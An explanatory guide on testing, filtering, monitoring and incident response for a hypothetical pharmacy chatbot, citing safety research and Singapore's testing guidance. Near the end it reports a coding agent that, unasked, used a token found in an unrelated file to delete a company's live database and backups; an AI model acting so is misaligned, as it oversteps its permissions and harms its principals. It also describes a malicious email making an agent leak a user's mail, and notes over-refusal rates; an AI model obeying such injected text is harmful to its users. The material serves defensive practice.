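The hypothetical firm can return to the starting model or try to repair the new one. Repair can take only a few examples. Guo and colleagues trained their damaged models further on examples of correct refusals. In a model fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples, 10 refusals brought unsafe answers down to 0%, and after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 refusals were enough. The timing seems to matter, because a model given 256 extra safety examples before the harmless fine-tuning ended up with 85.7% unsafe answers, more than the model without them.

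LoRA is a sensible default for small datasets, given how much safety it preserved with 100 examples. Qi and colleagues also found that lower learning rates and larger batches, which make training steps smaller and steadier, generally did less harm. The model still needs a retest with either method. Having the starting model rewrite the training answers might help too, judging by the experiment with self-written answers, but the firm would have to check that the rewritten answers kept the facts.

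These safety measures make a model less useful in ways that the usual tests can miss. In the repairs by Guo and colleagues, most scores for knowledge and reading hardly changed, though one model lost 10.6 points on a reading test. Those tests do not count harmless questions that the model wrongly refuses. *PsychoSafe* (2026) counted these refusals when it tested a detailed safety instruction on a model with no extra training. The model refused 78.5% of unsafe requests, up from 59.0%, but also 24.0% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, up from 13.2%. A pharmacy gets many questions like these, such as what kills head lice. The firm should therefore add perhaps 100 harmless but alarming-sounding questions to every run and compare the results as it does for the safety prompts.

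Refusal examples also restore only the model's refusals. The firm's worst failure is an assistant that answers an ordinary question without asking what other medicines the person takes, and very little of the research measures that. The safety examples should therefore include conversations where the right response is a question or a referral to the pharmacist. They must not include any of the 500 test prompts, or the model may pass the test by memorising the answers.

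### When someone else changes the model

Even a careful team that uses a hosted model can face the same problem when the upstream developer updates it. On Li and colleagues' medical questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 gave unsafe answers to 0.2% and the later GPT-5.5 to 4.1%, or roughly 2 and 45 questions out of 1,100. A team that switched to GPT-5.5 because it assumed the newer model was safer would have been wrong on this test.

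The before-and-after comparison also works when the host updates the model, but the host may change many things at once, so the team cannot isolate the cause of a difference. After the host retires the old version, the team cannot return to it or rerun the "before" half of the test, and the only baseline is the answers it saved.

If the host offers fixed, dated versions, the team should use one and test its successor before switching. If it does not, the team can run the safety prompts every week and compare each run with the last accepted one. With a significance cut-off of 0.05, a year of weekly tests could produce two or three false alarms even if nothing changed. A stricter cut-off, such as 0.001, would make false alarms rare but would miss smaller declines, so the team should repeat the test after an alarm at 0.05 before taking the product offline.

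## Testing the finished application before release

To judge whether a product is safe enough to release, a team needs application-level evaluation, which means testing the finished product with its instructions, documents, tools and filters in place. A before-and-after comparison can show that a change has made the model worse, but it can't establish whether the product is safe enough.

### Why general benchmarks do not settle the question

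Most general safety benchmarks test a model by itself, in conditions unlike those of any product. Goh and colleagues give several examples. SafetyBench uses multiple-choice questions, a format customers never use. AIR-Bench 2024 sends its prompts directly to models, without the other parts of an application. HarmBench acknowledges that filters matter but leaves them out of its tests, probably because there are too many possible combinations.

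A benchmark may also count the wrong answers as safe. Goh and colleagues describe a refund chatbot whose owner wants it to stay out of conversations about self-harm. A general safety classifier would pass a kind and sensible reply, although the owner counts anything except a refusal as a failure. In other applications, a refusal can be the wrong answer. One of the agency's sample prompts for medical advice, a subject its chatbots should normally avoid, asks whether Panadol and an antihistamine can be taken together. This is an ordinary question for a pharmacy assistant, and refusing it would be useless to the customer even though the agency's standard would count the refusal as safe.

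Some dangers vary too much between applications for a general test to exist. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) points out in its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) that data leakage depends on which sensitive data an application can reach, such as the pharmacy's orders. The developers whom Gao and colleagues studied complained of a lack of standard benchmarks. Better benchmarks would help with common problems, but each team would still have to write some of its own tests.

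### Two testing methods from Singapore

Goh and colleagues divide the work into choosing the risks and testing for them. To choose the risks, a team collects candidates from public lists and laws and works out how each risk could appear in its own product. Legal, product, technical and compliance staff then check the result. The researchers advise teams to concentrate on harms that could happen now, and to split a category only if its parts need different treatment. For example, their agency splits hateful content into two levels because a discriminatory remark might call for a warning, while open hate speech might call for a ban.

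The team then writes prompts that should each target one risk, have a clear meaning and sound like something a user would type. "How to beat someone" is a poor test for violent content because it could be about chess. The agency included prompts in Singlish, the local form of English, because models trained mainly on Western text may miss local meanings.

A program sends every test prompt to the whole application and collects the answers, without looking at the parts inside. A grader, which can be a list of key phrases, a trained classifier or a second language model, marks each answer as safe or unsafe. The safety score is the share of answers marked safe. Goh and colleagues tell teams to check the grader, ideally against human labels.

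In the agency's pilot, the two chatbots answered in different ways, and a second model was the best tool for recognising refusals from both. Testing revealed risks that the developers could deal with before release, and it made the people responsible more confident. The pilot is good evidence that a team can carry out the method, but weak evidence of how much harm it prevents, because the researchers published no scores and had no untested chatbots for comparison.

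IMDA's guide is voluntary. It draws on tests by more than 30 companies and on the experience of Goh's agency, so any agreement between the guide and the agency is not fully independent.

| Question | Goh and colleagues | IMDA |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks? | Undesirable content, specialised advice and political content, for this agency | Inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leakage and weakness against attacks |
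| What does the team test? | The whole application | The whole application, then its parts, to find the cause of a failure |
| How many prompts? | Start small and expand | At least 30–50 for a narrow topic and 100–200 for a wider one |
| When does the team set the pass mark? | It can use the first results as a baseline | Before testing; any later change needs evidence and a written reason |
| What about needless refusals? | Measure usefulness separately | Test helpfulness alongside undesirable content and data leakage |
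| What about long conversations? | Left for future work | Have people or an attacking model probe the application over many messages |

IMDA's guide suits the pharmacy assistant better, mainly because it covers inaccuracy. Its advice on pass marks is also safer, because a team that sees its first score before deciding what is acceptable may settle for that score.

### From a list of dangers to a release decision

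The invented firm already has a list of unacceptable outcomes from choosing its model. It can turn that list into a release test in five steps:

| Step | Who does what | Done when |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The product lead and the pharmacist rewrite each outcome as a pass-or-fail requirement | Two people grade the same 50 answers separately and agree on at least 48 |
| Cases | The engineer collects messages from real use, the pharmacist and people trying to misuse the assistant | Every requirement has at least 30 cases |
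| Grading | The engineer assigns each requirement to a program, a person or a second model | The firm has measured the second model's errors against the pharmacist's labels |
| Threshold | The product lead and the pharmacy chain agree on what would stop the release | Both have signed and dated the limits, and nobody has seen a result |
| Decision | The product lead releases the assistant or sends it back | The record contains the result, the reason and a name |

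The requirement "must not approve dangerous combinations" is too vague to grade consistently. A better one is that if a customer asks about taking a medicine without saying what else they take, the assistant must ask or refer them to the pharmacist before approving it. Two graders can apply that rule without knowing whether the customer takes a drug that might interact with the medicine, such as warfarin.

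Test cases from the three sources reveal different faults. Old chats contain misspellings, half-finished questions and worries that nobody at the firm would think of. The pharmacist knows which rare questions are dangerous. Someone who sets out to misuse the assistant will try things that honest customers and pharmacists don't, such as posing as a former partner.

The 500 safety prompts come mostly from the pharmacist and the misuse attempts, so they include far more dangerous situations than a normal day's messages. If the assistant fails 2% of them, it will not necessarily fail 2% of customers. To estimate the failure rate in use, the firm needs a separate random sample of ordinary messages, which it must set aside before fine-tuning. Old chats with shop staff are an imperfect source because people may write differently to a machine. A small trial with real customers, in which a pharmacist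 approves each answer before it goes out, would give a better sample.

A program should grade answers wherever a fixed rule is enough. For example, it can compare every order number in an answer with the customer's orders, and it will give the same result each time. A pharmacist should grade the most serious medical cases. A second model can sort the thousands of answers that nobody has time to read.

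IMDA recommends "hard gates" for severe or irreversible harm, meaning that one test failure stops the release. The firm might allow no failures on overdoses, dangerous combinations or other customers' data, and a failure rate of at most 2% on the remaining prompts. It should also limit refusals, perhaps to five of its 100 harmless but alarming-sounding questions, because otherwise the assistant could pass by refusing everything. For ordinary advice, the firm can compare the assistant with shop staff by having the pharmacist grade old staff answers and new assistant answers together, without knowing which are which.

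IMDA reports that Litmus, the testing service Goh's agency developed after its pilot, has a default threshold of 95% safe responses. Even with that threshold, a single failure involving harmful specialised advice requires investigation. An average can hide the most serious failures, so someone has to read every failed response, whatever the overall score.

The decision record can fit on two pages. It should identify the exact weights, instructions, documents and filters that the firm tested. It should also list the limits, the results and what the firm did about each failure. If the firm relaxed a limit after testing, the record should give the evidence for doing so. IMDA warns that thresholds "should not be quietly changed to achieve a pass".

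### What 600 clean results prove

Suppose the firm tests the assistant on 600 representative messages and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a result is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/600) ≈ 0.00498, or about 3/600 = 0.5%

If the true rate were higher than 0.5%, a test of this size would find at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so the firm can be fairly confident that the rate is no higher. But a rate of 0.5% would still mean 100 failures in a day's 20,000 messages.

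Dividing three by the number of clean cases gives a good approximation for any large sample:

| Cases with no failure | 95% upper bound | Failures this allows in 20,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 300 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2 |

Detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000 prompts. A footnote in IMDA's official guide mistakenly puts the number at roughly 10,000, which would give about 63% confidence.

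The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **The cases are a random sample of what customers will send.** If the sample contains only daytime messages in fluent English, the bound does not apply to anyone else.
- **The cases are independent.** If the 600 cases are really 100 questions in six wordings each, the evidence could be worth as little as 100 cases. The bound would then be about 3%, or 600 failures a day.
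- **The grader catches every failure.** If it misses one in ten, the bound rises to about 0.56%.
- **The product stays the same.** After a change to the model, instructions or documents, the firm needs a new test.

The firm also has to choose which messages to sample. Of its 40,000 old chats, 3,000 mention a medicine. If live messages follow the same pattern, about 1,500 of the day's 20,000 messages will mention one, but a random sample of 600 would include only about 45. Even if the application passed all 45, its failure rate on those messages could still be over 6%, or nearly 100 failures a day. If all 600 cases were about medicines and it passed every one, there could still be as many as seven or eight failures a day. The firm could then test orders and opening hours with a smaller sample.

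A single failure among 600 random cases raises the upper bound to about 0.8%. The firm should not dismiss that failure as a fluke and keep quoting 0.5%.

### How reliable models are as graders

In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models grade answers to about 350 prompts. Some prompts concerned violence, crime or self-harm, while others asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for automated decisions about people. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When the models judged whether English answers were safe, alpha was 0.60 for the violent and criminal topics but −0.04 for advice and decisions.

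The graders still gave matching labels 74% of the time in the second group. If most graders call nearly everything safe, they will often agree even if they can't tell good answers from bad ones. A firm told that its grader "agrees with people 95% of the time" should therefore ask how often a grader that called every answer safe would agree with them.

Part of the disagreement was about policy. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe because it held that a model should not give such advice at all. A requirement that states precisely whether the model may give it could settle that. The researchers also read a sample of Gemini 2.5 Flash's judgements and found it better at recognising appropriate content than at noticing what was missing, which is more worrying for a pharmacy. In one case, it called an answer without warnings safe in English but unsafe in a Hindi translation. The invented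 assistant's ibuprofen mistake is also an omission.

This study had no human labels, so it shows that the graders disagreed but not which were right. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four specialised safety graders with human labels on 6,642 answers to adversarial prompts. On average, the graders did only slightly better than a coin toss. However, people had labelled only answers that another grader had flagged as harmful. This left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to grade, so the result measures the graders' accuracy on hard cases, not their overall accuracy.

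Other results are more encouraging. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), model graders agreed with three human annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with one another, though on only 80 samples. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), people labeled 136 of 300 answers unsafe and GPT-4o labeled 150. Those totals are close, but there could still be many disagreements over individual answers that cancel out.

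Using several graders does not guarantee a reliable result. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) graded roughly 280,000 answers by majority vote among three open-weight models, and all three agreed on only about 22% of them. Two of the models had only 4 and 8 billion parameters, and larger models might agree more often.

These results suggest that a model can help with grading, but that its accuracy on one task doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on another. The invented firm should therefore check its grader's accuracy on the assistant's own answers against the pharmacist's labels. It should also ask the grader narrow questions, such as "Did the assistant ask about other medicines before approving this one?" Even narrow questions don't guarantee reliable grading. In the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, alpha was only 0.13 on whether an answer to the advice and decision prompts gave warnings.

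Asking each question several times makes a false alarm more likely. If a grader wrongly flags 3% of good answers, and the firm asks each question five times and fails the question if any answer is flagged, about 14% of the questions will fail even if every answer is good. A person should check flagged answers before the firm counts them as failures.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Suppose the grading model flags 6% of the assistant's answers. Judged against the pharmacist's labels, it catches 90% of true failures (its sensitivity) and clears 97% of good answers (its specificity). The 6% includes false alarms and leaves out missed failures, so it is not the failure rate.

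*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. If θ is the true failure rate, the grader flags 90% of the failures and 3% of everything else:

0.06 = 0.90θ + 0.03(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives:

θ = (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.87 ≈ 3.4%

Of 10,000 answers, about 345 are failures. The grader catches 310 of them and misses 35. It also flags 290 of the 9,655 good answers, so nearly half of its 600 flags are false alarms.

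The correction works only if the answers again represent real use, the pharmacist's labels are right, and the grader makes errors at the same rates on the new answers as on the ones the pharmacist labelled. The last assumption can easily fail. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models' answers to biology questions. One real grader's sensitivity plus specificity minus one was 0.53 on the first model's answers and 0.18 on the second's, compared with 0.87 for the invented grader. When Fiedler applied error rates measured on one model's answers to both models, one comparison showed the worse model as better, with high confidence. The firm should therefore measure its grader's errors again after fine-tuning or changing the model.

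The correction is also unreliable when failures are rare. This grader would flag 3% of answers even if the assistant never failed, so a flagged share of 2% would give a negative failure rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%, and set the corrected estimate to zero whenever the flagged share fell below 3.2%. An estimate of zero does not mean there were no failures. If the assistant's true failure rate were 0.5%, the grader would flag about 3.4% of its answers, which is very hard to distinguish from the 3% it would flag anyway.

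The 3.4% estimate also needs a margin of error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that includes the uncertainty in the grader's measured error rates. If the firm had graded 2,000 answers and measured the error rates on 100 known failures and 300 known good answers, the 95% interval would run from about 0.6% to 5.8%, or about 120 to 1,150 failures a day.

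Those 400 human labels would give a more precise estimate on their own. If the pharmacist read 400 random answers and found the same failure rate, the margin of error would be about 1.8 percentage points either way, compared with 2.6 for the corrected estimate. Lee and colleagues found something similar with real data. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, none of the seven graders they tested would have given a more precise estimate than using the same human labels directly, though one would have on an easier benchmark.

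The grader is most useful here for choosing which answers the pharmacist reads. If she reads all 120 flagged answers and 280 random ones from the rest, she can count the real failures among the flags and estimate how many the grader missed. The margin of error then falls to roughly one percentage point, and she still reads 400 answers. This method also doesn't depend on error rates from an earlier test.

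### Common mistakes

Test questions are often tidier than what real users write. IMDA recommends adding misspellings, different types of user and indirect questions. Ready-made tests are quick to start with, but they don't cover what is specific to a product. CheckMate, a volunteer service that checks suspicious WhatsApp messages, had the assurance company Advai test it with 300 prompts from one public benchmark and 100 from another. Advai also wrote 386 prompts with tricks such as doctored content and the small alterations scammers make. IMDA reports that tests written for the service were essential for finding weaknesses specific to it.

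AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* explains how to use a free tool that runs tests from IMDA's guide and returns a grade from A to E. The user chooses the number of prompts, so an A could be based on very few.

When a team repeatedly adds instructions to fix test failures and reruns the same test, the application eventually passes every case, but its score no longer predicts how it will handle new ones. An application can also pass by luck. One with a 0.5% failure rate has about a 5% chance of passing 600 cases without a failure. If the team tried 20 equally bad versions and the results were independent, there would be about a 64% chance that at least one passed. The team should use one set of cases for repairs and keep another unused until the release decision. If the application fails the second set, the team can use those cases for repairs but needs new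 ones for the next decision.

Tests of single messages can miss failures that appear only in long conversations. FoloToy's bear, for example, became less safe over ten minutes or more. A customer might mention warfarin to the pharmacy assistant in the third message, discuss a late delivery for 20 messages and then ask for something for a headache. The assistant should still take the warfarin into account. The firm could run 100 such conversations and count how many contain a failure and how many messages pass before the first failure. This gives a failure rate per conversation, not per message. If none of the 100 had a failure, the upper bound on that rate would still be about 3% for conversations like these.

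Developers should test how the application uses tools as well as what it answers, because an answer can be correct even when the application took a wrong action. For example, an assistant might look up the wrong order and still be right that a customer's order is on its way, because both orders have the same status. Using a copy of the order system, developers should check which tool the assistant called, what details it passed and what came back. They should include a lookup that times out, since the assistant might respond by inventing a delivery date. IMDA also recommends hiding instructions in a document and then asking ordinary questions that cause the application to retrieve it, to see whether the application obeys them.

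Teams that build agents will need more than IMDA's guide, which covers text-based applications and leaves most tests for agents to later versions. AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* lists a separate framework for deploying agents responsibly, updated in May 2026.

### Whether application testing lets upstream developers off

Goh and colleagues argue that application tests should "complement, not replace" upstream developers' rigorous evaluations. They are responding to an objection they raise against their own method, that upstream developers might feel less need to test their models if every product team tests its own application.

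The reply is right that neither side can do the other's tests. But describing what should happen gives upstream developers no reason to keep testing, so the cost could still shift to the firms that build on their models. If a model handles overdose questions badly, each of those firms may have to pay an expert to find a fault that the upstream developer could have found once.

When the assistant fails a test, the engineer can send the same message to the original model, without the firm's instructions, documents or fine-tuning, to see whether it fails too. If it does, the firm should report the case to the model's developer and ask what tests the developer ran on the subject. The firm must still fix or block the fault in its own product before release, because the developer may not reply.

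## Releasing the product, watching it and responding to incidents

A product that has passed its tests will still fail sometimes. The invented firm's assistant handled 600 test messages without a failure, but it could still fail as many as 100 times a day, so the firm needs controls that limit the damage and a way to notice it. An assistant that cannot access other customers' records cannot reveal them, whatever the model writes, while a warning on the screen helps only the people who read it. A team should start by limiting what the product can access, then use filters, approvals, warnings and a gradual release for the remaining risks.

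### Limiting purpose, data and tools

The invented firm decides that its assistant will handle orders and opening hours, quote the leaflets and pass questions about doses to a pharmacist. It can write these rules into the model's instructions, but the model may not follow them. Leaving out a tool is more dependable, because an assistant with no tool for cancelling orders cannot cancel the wrong one.

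For each tool, the team should record what it can read, what it can change and which credential it uses. A credential, such as a password or an access token, works for whoever holds it, including an agent that finds it in a file. The team can limit a credential to certain actions (such as reading orders but not changing them), one system (such as the test copy) or a short period. The invented order tool needs a credential that lets it read only the logged-in customer's orders and expires when the customer logs out.

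Checking each permission separately is not enough, because harmless actions can do harm in combination. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) gives this warning in its report on the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, a meeting of more than 45 specialists in San Francisco in November 2024. In one example, a banking agent is allowed to view balances, save payment details and schedule payments. It could send three transfers of $9,999 at 3 a.m. without setting off the alarm that a single transfer of $30,000 would trigger.

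A pharmacy has the same problem. Changing a delivery address and reordering a repeat prescription are both routine, but a thief who did both with a stolen login would receive someone else's medicine. If the invented firm ever adds tools for these two tasks, the order system could refuse to send medicines to a new address until the customer confirms it by phone.

### How a content filter works

An input filter checks the user's message before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the model's answer before the user sees it. Many filters are machine-learning models. Some are small classifiers, and others are language models trained to compare a text with a list of forbidden categories. A typical classifier gives the text a score, and the team chooses the threshold above which the product blocks the text, replaces it or sends it to a person.

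Input and output filters catch different failures. An input filter is useful against people who try to make the model ignore its instructions. When a customer on warfarin asks about ibuprofen, the message is harmless, so only an output filter could stop the dangerous answer, and it would have to recognise that the assistant had failed to ask a question it should have asked.

Filters also make users wait. François and colleagues suggest running a small, fast filter in the live product and a larger, slower one on the logs afterwards. Their example pairs a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard with a 27-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma. The team can use the larger filter to find what the smaller one misses, though too late to protect the customer who has already read the answer.

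### The cost of catching more

Suppose that 100 of the invented assistant's 20,000 daily messages are harmful, and that the firm's filter catches 90% of them and wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless messages. These rates are illustrative.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 398 | 19,502 | 19,900 |
| Total | 488 | 19,512 | 20,000 |

Only 90 of the 488 blocked messages, or about 18%, are harmful. There are 199 harmless messages for every harmful one, so wrongly blocking even 2% of the harmless messages produces far more false alarms than there are harmful messages. The same filter would look excellent on a test set in which half the messages were harmful, because 98% of the messages it blocked would be harmful. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because this filter classifies 98% of the day's messages correctly, while a filter that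 blocked nothing would classify 99.5% correctly.

Changing the threshold exchanges one kind of mistake for the other, as these invented settings show:

| Setting | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages blocked | Harmful share of blocked messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: catches 70%, wrongly blocks 0.3% | 30 | 60 | 54% |
| Middle: catches 90%, wrongly blocks 2% | 10 | 398 | 18% |
| Strict: catches 97%, wrongly blocks 6% | 3 | 1,194 | 8% |

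Moving from the middle setting to the strict one stops seven more harmful messages and blocks 796 more harmless ones, or about 114 for each harmful message stopped. Blocking that many is not justified if the harmful messages are insults but may be if they are about overdoses, so the firm should set a separate threshold for each kind of harm.

The right threshold also depends on how the product responds to a blocked message. François and colleagues warn that refusals can themselves do harm in high-risk situations, and a standard refusal would be a terrible reply to someone who has just swallowed a packet of paracetamol. If the overdose filter instead shows the emergency number and offers to connect the customer to a pharmacist, a false alarm delays the customer by only a few seconds, so the firm can use a strict setting.

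At one minute per message, a person would need more than eight hours a day to check the 488 messages that the middle setting blocks. The firm could first pass them to a larger model. If that model kept 95% of the harmful ones blocked and cleared 90% of the false alarms, about 86 harmful and 40 harmless messages would remain, which a person could read in about two hours. But the number of harmful messages that get through would rise from 10 to about 14. This estimate assumes that the larger model is as accurate on these messages as on ordinary ones. If both models had learned from similar data, the larger one might repeat many of the first one's mistakes.

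### What the Columbia Convening found missing

François and colleagues compared 20 filters and toolkits for building filters. Thirteen worked only in English, most handled only text, and 18 gave no reason for their decisions, so a developer could not easily tell why a filter had flagged a harmless message. Many filters apply a fixed list of rules that may not suit the product, and some developers use filters trained on isolated texts to judge conversations.

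There was also no standard way to compare filters, so each team had to find the faults itself. Perspective API, Google's tool for scoring abusive comments, appeared to block more content in German than in other languages. Its early versions also rated comments as more toxic if they contained words such as "Muslim" or "gay". The invented firm should measure wrongly blocked messages separately for each language its customers use. Otherwise, an acceptable average could hide a filter that wrongly blocks one in ten Turkish speakers.

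The participants found few tools for monitoring a model's safety in production and judged defences for agents limited. They also wanted a "cookbook" to help developers choose rules and tools for their own product. After the meeting, Columbia and Mozilla launched ROOST, a project that builds open-source safety tools. The paper dates from April 2025, so its list of filters is out of date.

Newer filters may not solve the pharmacy's problem. Llama Guard has a category for specialised advice, but a pharmacy assistant gives such advice all day, so the firm needs a filter that separates correct advice from dangerous advice. François and colleagues point to a method for building a custom filter from a few hundred examples. The firm could use the answers that the pharmacist graded during testing, as long as it sets some aside to measure how well the filter works.

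### Approval for actions that are hard to undo

Filters check text, but an agent can also send a payment or delete a file. François and colleagues describe limiting the agent's spending and requiring the user to approve any action that changes something. Both controls interrupt the agent's work, and companies differ in how much interruption they accept. In early 2025, OpenAI's web agent Operator asked users before consequential steps such as sending an email. Convergence AI's rival agent, Proxy, had no such defences. Sayash Kapoor, one of the paper's co-authors, found that a single malicious email could make Proxy send summaries of all the user's emails to an attacker.

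An approval step is useful only if the agent cannot approve its own actions. In the hypothetical assistant, the firm's code should display the order number, the items and a "cancel this order" button, and the order system should accept a cancellation only from that button. If the model wrote the confirmation message, it could describe one order and cancel another. The firm should also ask for approval rarely, because customers who must approve every lookup will soon press the button without reading.

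Making the action reversible is often better. The order system could hold each cancellation for an hour so that the customer can restore the order with one click. Actions that can't be reversed need a pharmacist's approval. For example, the pharmacy can't undo a delivery of medicine once a stranger has opened the parcel.

### Warnings and a gradual release

Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), in its later edition for open models, recommends that application developers tell users when content is AI-generated. That is useful, but customers also need to know what the product cannot do. A line beneath any answer about a painkiller could state that the assistant does not know what other medicines the customer takes, and give the pharmacy's phone number. A specific warning shown with the answer is more likely to help than a page of terms. It still cannot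 replace having the assistant ask about other medicines, since a customer on warfarin may not realise that the warfarin matters.

Partnership on AI addresses its advice on staged release to the organisations that publish models, which cannot recall the weights afterwards. Product teams have just as much reason to release in stages, and it is easier for them, because they can withdraw a product from most users in minutes. The invented firm's plan might look like this:

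| Stage | Messages a day | What the pharmacist reads | Failures a day at a rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of customers | 200 | Every answer, on the same day | 1 |
| 10% of customers | 2,000 | All answers about medicines, about 150 | 10 |
| All customers | 20,000 | Flagged answers and a random sample | 100 |

After 15 days in the first stage, the pharmacist will have read 3,000 answers. If none of them is a failure, the firm can be 95% confident that the failure rate among such customers is below about 0.1%, a limit five times lower than its release test could establish. The firm should choose the customers at random, because volunteers are likely to be younger and more comfortable with chat assistants. It should also write down in advance which results would make it move the release back a stage, for the same reason that it set its test limits before seeing results.

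### What to log and how to hear about problems

Gao and colleagues list insufficient methods for monitoring and maintenance among the difficulties developers reported. Partnership on AI tells application developers to watch how people use their products and to act promptly on reports, while balancing this against privacy. It leaves each team to decide what to measure and how much data to keep.

A team that logs everything creates a new danger, because the logs can leak. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews found 17.6 million files from the AI service 302.ai in open online storage, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information. Nobody has confirmed that a malicious person copied the files. A similar leak from a pharmacy would expose people's illnesses.

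The invented firm could keep two kinds of record. The first is a technical record of each message, with the time, the product version, the tools the assistant called, the documents it retrieved and what the filters did. The firm keeps this record for a year. It protects the record because even the title of a retrieved leaflet can reveal an illness. The second is the text of the conversations, which the firm stores separately in encrypted form, lets two named employees read and deletes after 30 days. This deletion limits what a thief could steal to about 600,000 messages at any time, compared with 7.3 million after a year without deletion.

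Deleting conversations also has a drawback, because the text might be gone by the time a customer who took the wrong dose for two months complains. The firm might therefore keep flagged medical conversations for longer and tell customers so. The retention periods here are only examples, and privacy law may require different ones.

A complaint button beside each answer could offer specific choices such as "wrong information about a medicine" or "showed someone else's details", which would give the firm much more information than a thumbs-down. Some customers will complain to a shop or by phone, so the chain's staff need to know where to send those complaints. Partnership on AI also recommends secure channels for outsiders and the company's own employees to report safety problems.

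Many people who receive bad advice don't report it because they never find out it was bad, so the pharmacist must also read a random sample of answers. Suppose she reads 50 of each day's 1,500 answers about medicines, and an update raises the failure rate among them to 1%. She has about a 39% chance of seeing a failure on the first day and a 97% chance within a week. By the end of that week, about 105 customers will have received a bad answer, so sampling is too slow to be the only safeguard.

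### Signals, retests and shutdown

Automatic counts show changes faster. The firm can track what share of messages the filters block, the assistant refuses, and the assistant passes to a pharmacist, along with tool errors and complaints per 1,000 conversations. None of these measures safety directly, but a sudden change in any of them means that something about the system or its use is different.

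If the filter normally blocks 488 messages a day, chance alone would rarely move the count by more than about 65 in either direction. Real counts vary more than that because events such as a flu outbreak change what people ask, so the firm should compare each day with recent days of the same kind. It should pay as much attention to a fall as to a rise, because a filter that blocks nothing all morning has probably stopped working.

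Published guidance gives product teams little help in deciding when to act. Partnership on AI does call for criteria for withdrawing a model, but it assigns that task to model publishers and hosting services. The invented firm has to write its own, for example:

| What happens | What the firm does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changes the model, instructions, documents, tools or filters | Repeats the release test before customers get the new version | Product lead |
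| A daily count stays outside its normal range for two days | Runs the safety prompts and reads 100 recent answers | Engineer |
| A complaint reveals a kind of failure that the tests do not cover | Writes new test cases and runs them that day | Engineer and pharmacist |
| The assistant gives dangerous advice about a medicine | Sends all medical questions to the pharmacy until the cause is known | Employee on duty |
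| One customer sees another's data | Switches off the order tool | Employee on duty |
| The filters or the logs stop working | Replaces the assistant with a page of phone numbers | Automatic |

The employee on duty must be able to shut the assistant down without asking anyone. An unnecessary shutdown might cause the chain an afternoon of extra phone calls, which is much less harmful than delaying a necessary one. But six people cannot watch an assistant day and night. The firm could let it answer questions about medicines only while a pharmacist is on duty, and limit it to orders and opening hours at other times.

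### When something goes wrong

Suppose the invented firm had missed the fault in its identity check, and a woman phones the pharmacy because her former partner knows which medicines she takes. The firm's response could go like this:

1. **Contain the harm.** The employee on duty switches off the order tool at once, before anyone knows the cause.
2. **Preserve the records.** An engineer copies the conversation, the tool calls and the exact product version to a protected folder, and exempts them from the 30-day deletion. Nobody updates or restarts anything until the copy is complete.
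3. **Inform the people who need to know.** The firm tells the pharmacy chain the same day. The chain tells the woman what her former partner saw, using a phone number that she has just confirmed, because he may be able to read messages to her account. The model's developer needs a report only if the model contributed to the failure.
4. **Correct the cause.** The engineer makes the tool take the customer's identity from the login. The firm then searches its technical records for other lookups in which the login and the requested customer did not match, since she may not be the only victim.
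5. **Add the case to the tests.** The original conversation, without the real names, becomes a permanent test along with several variations. The tool stays off until all of them pass.

*Public AI App Data Exposure* (Jungco, 2026) puts preserving evidence before containment in its list of steps. That advice is for companies whose data has already gone into a public AI app. A product that is still showing people's prescriptions is more urgent, and a good off switch does not destroy evidence.

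If the failure had been bad advice about an overdose, and the unmodified model gave the same advice, the third step would include reporting it to the model's developer, without the customer's details. The firm would do this because other products may have the same fault. Partnership on AI suggests contributing anonymised cases to the AI Incident Database for a similar reason. The law also requires some incidents to be reported by short deadlines, so the firm should find out in advance which reporting duties apply to it.

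### How a coding agent deleted a company's database

A case from 2026 shows how much permissions matter. PocketOS is a small company that makes software car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Crane, describes how he lost the database on 24 April. He was using Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Cursor's agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it had a problem with a credential.

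Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. The volume held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the recent backups.

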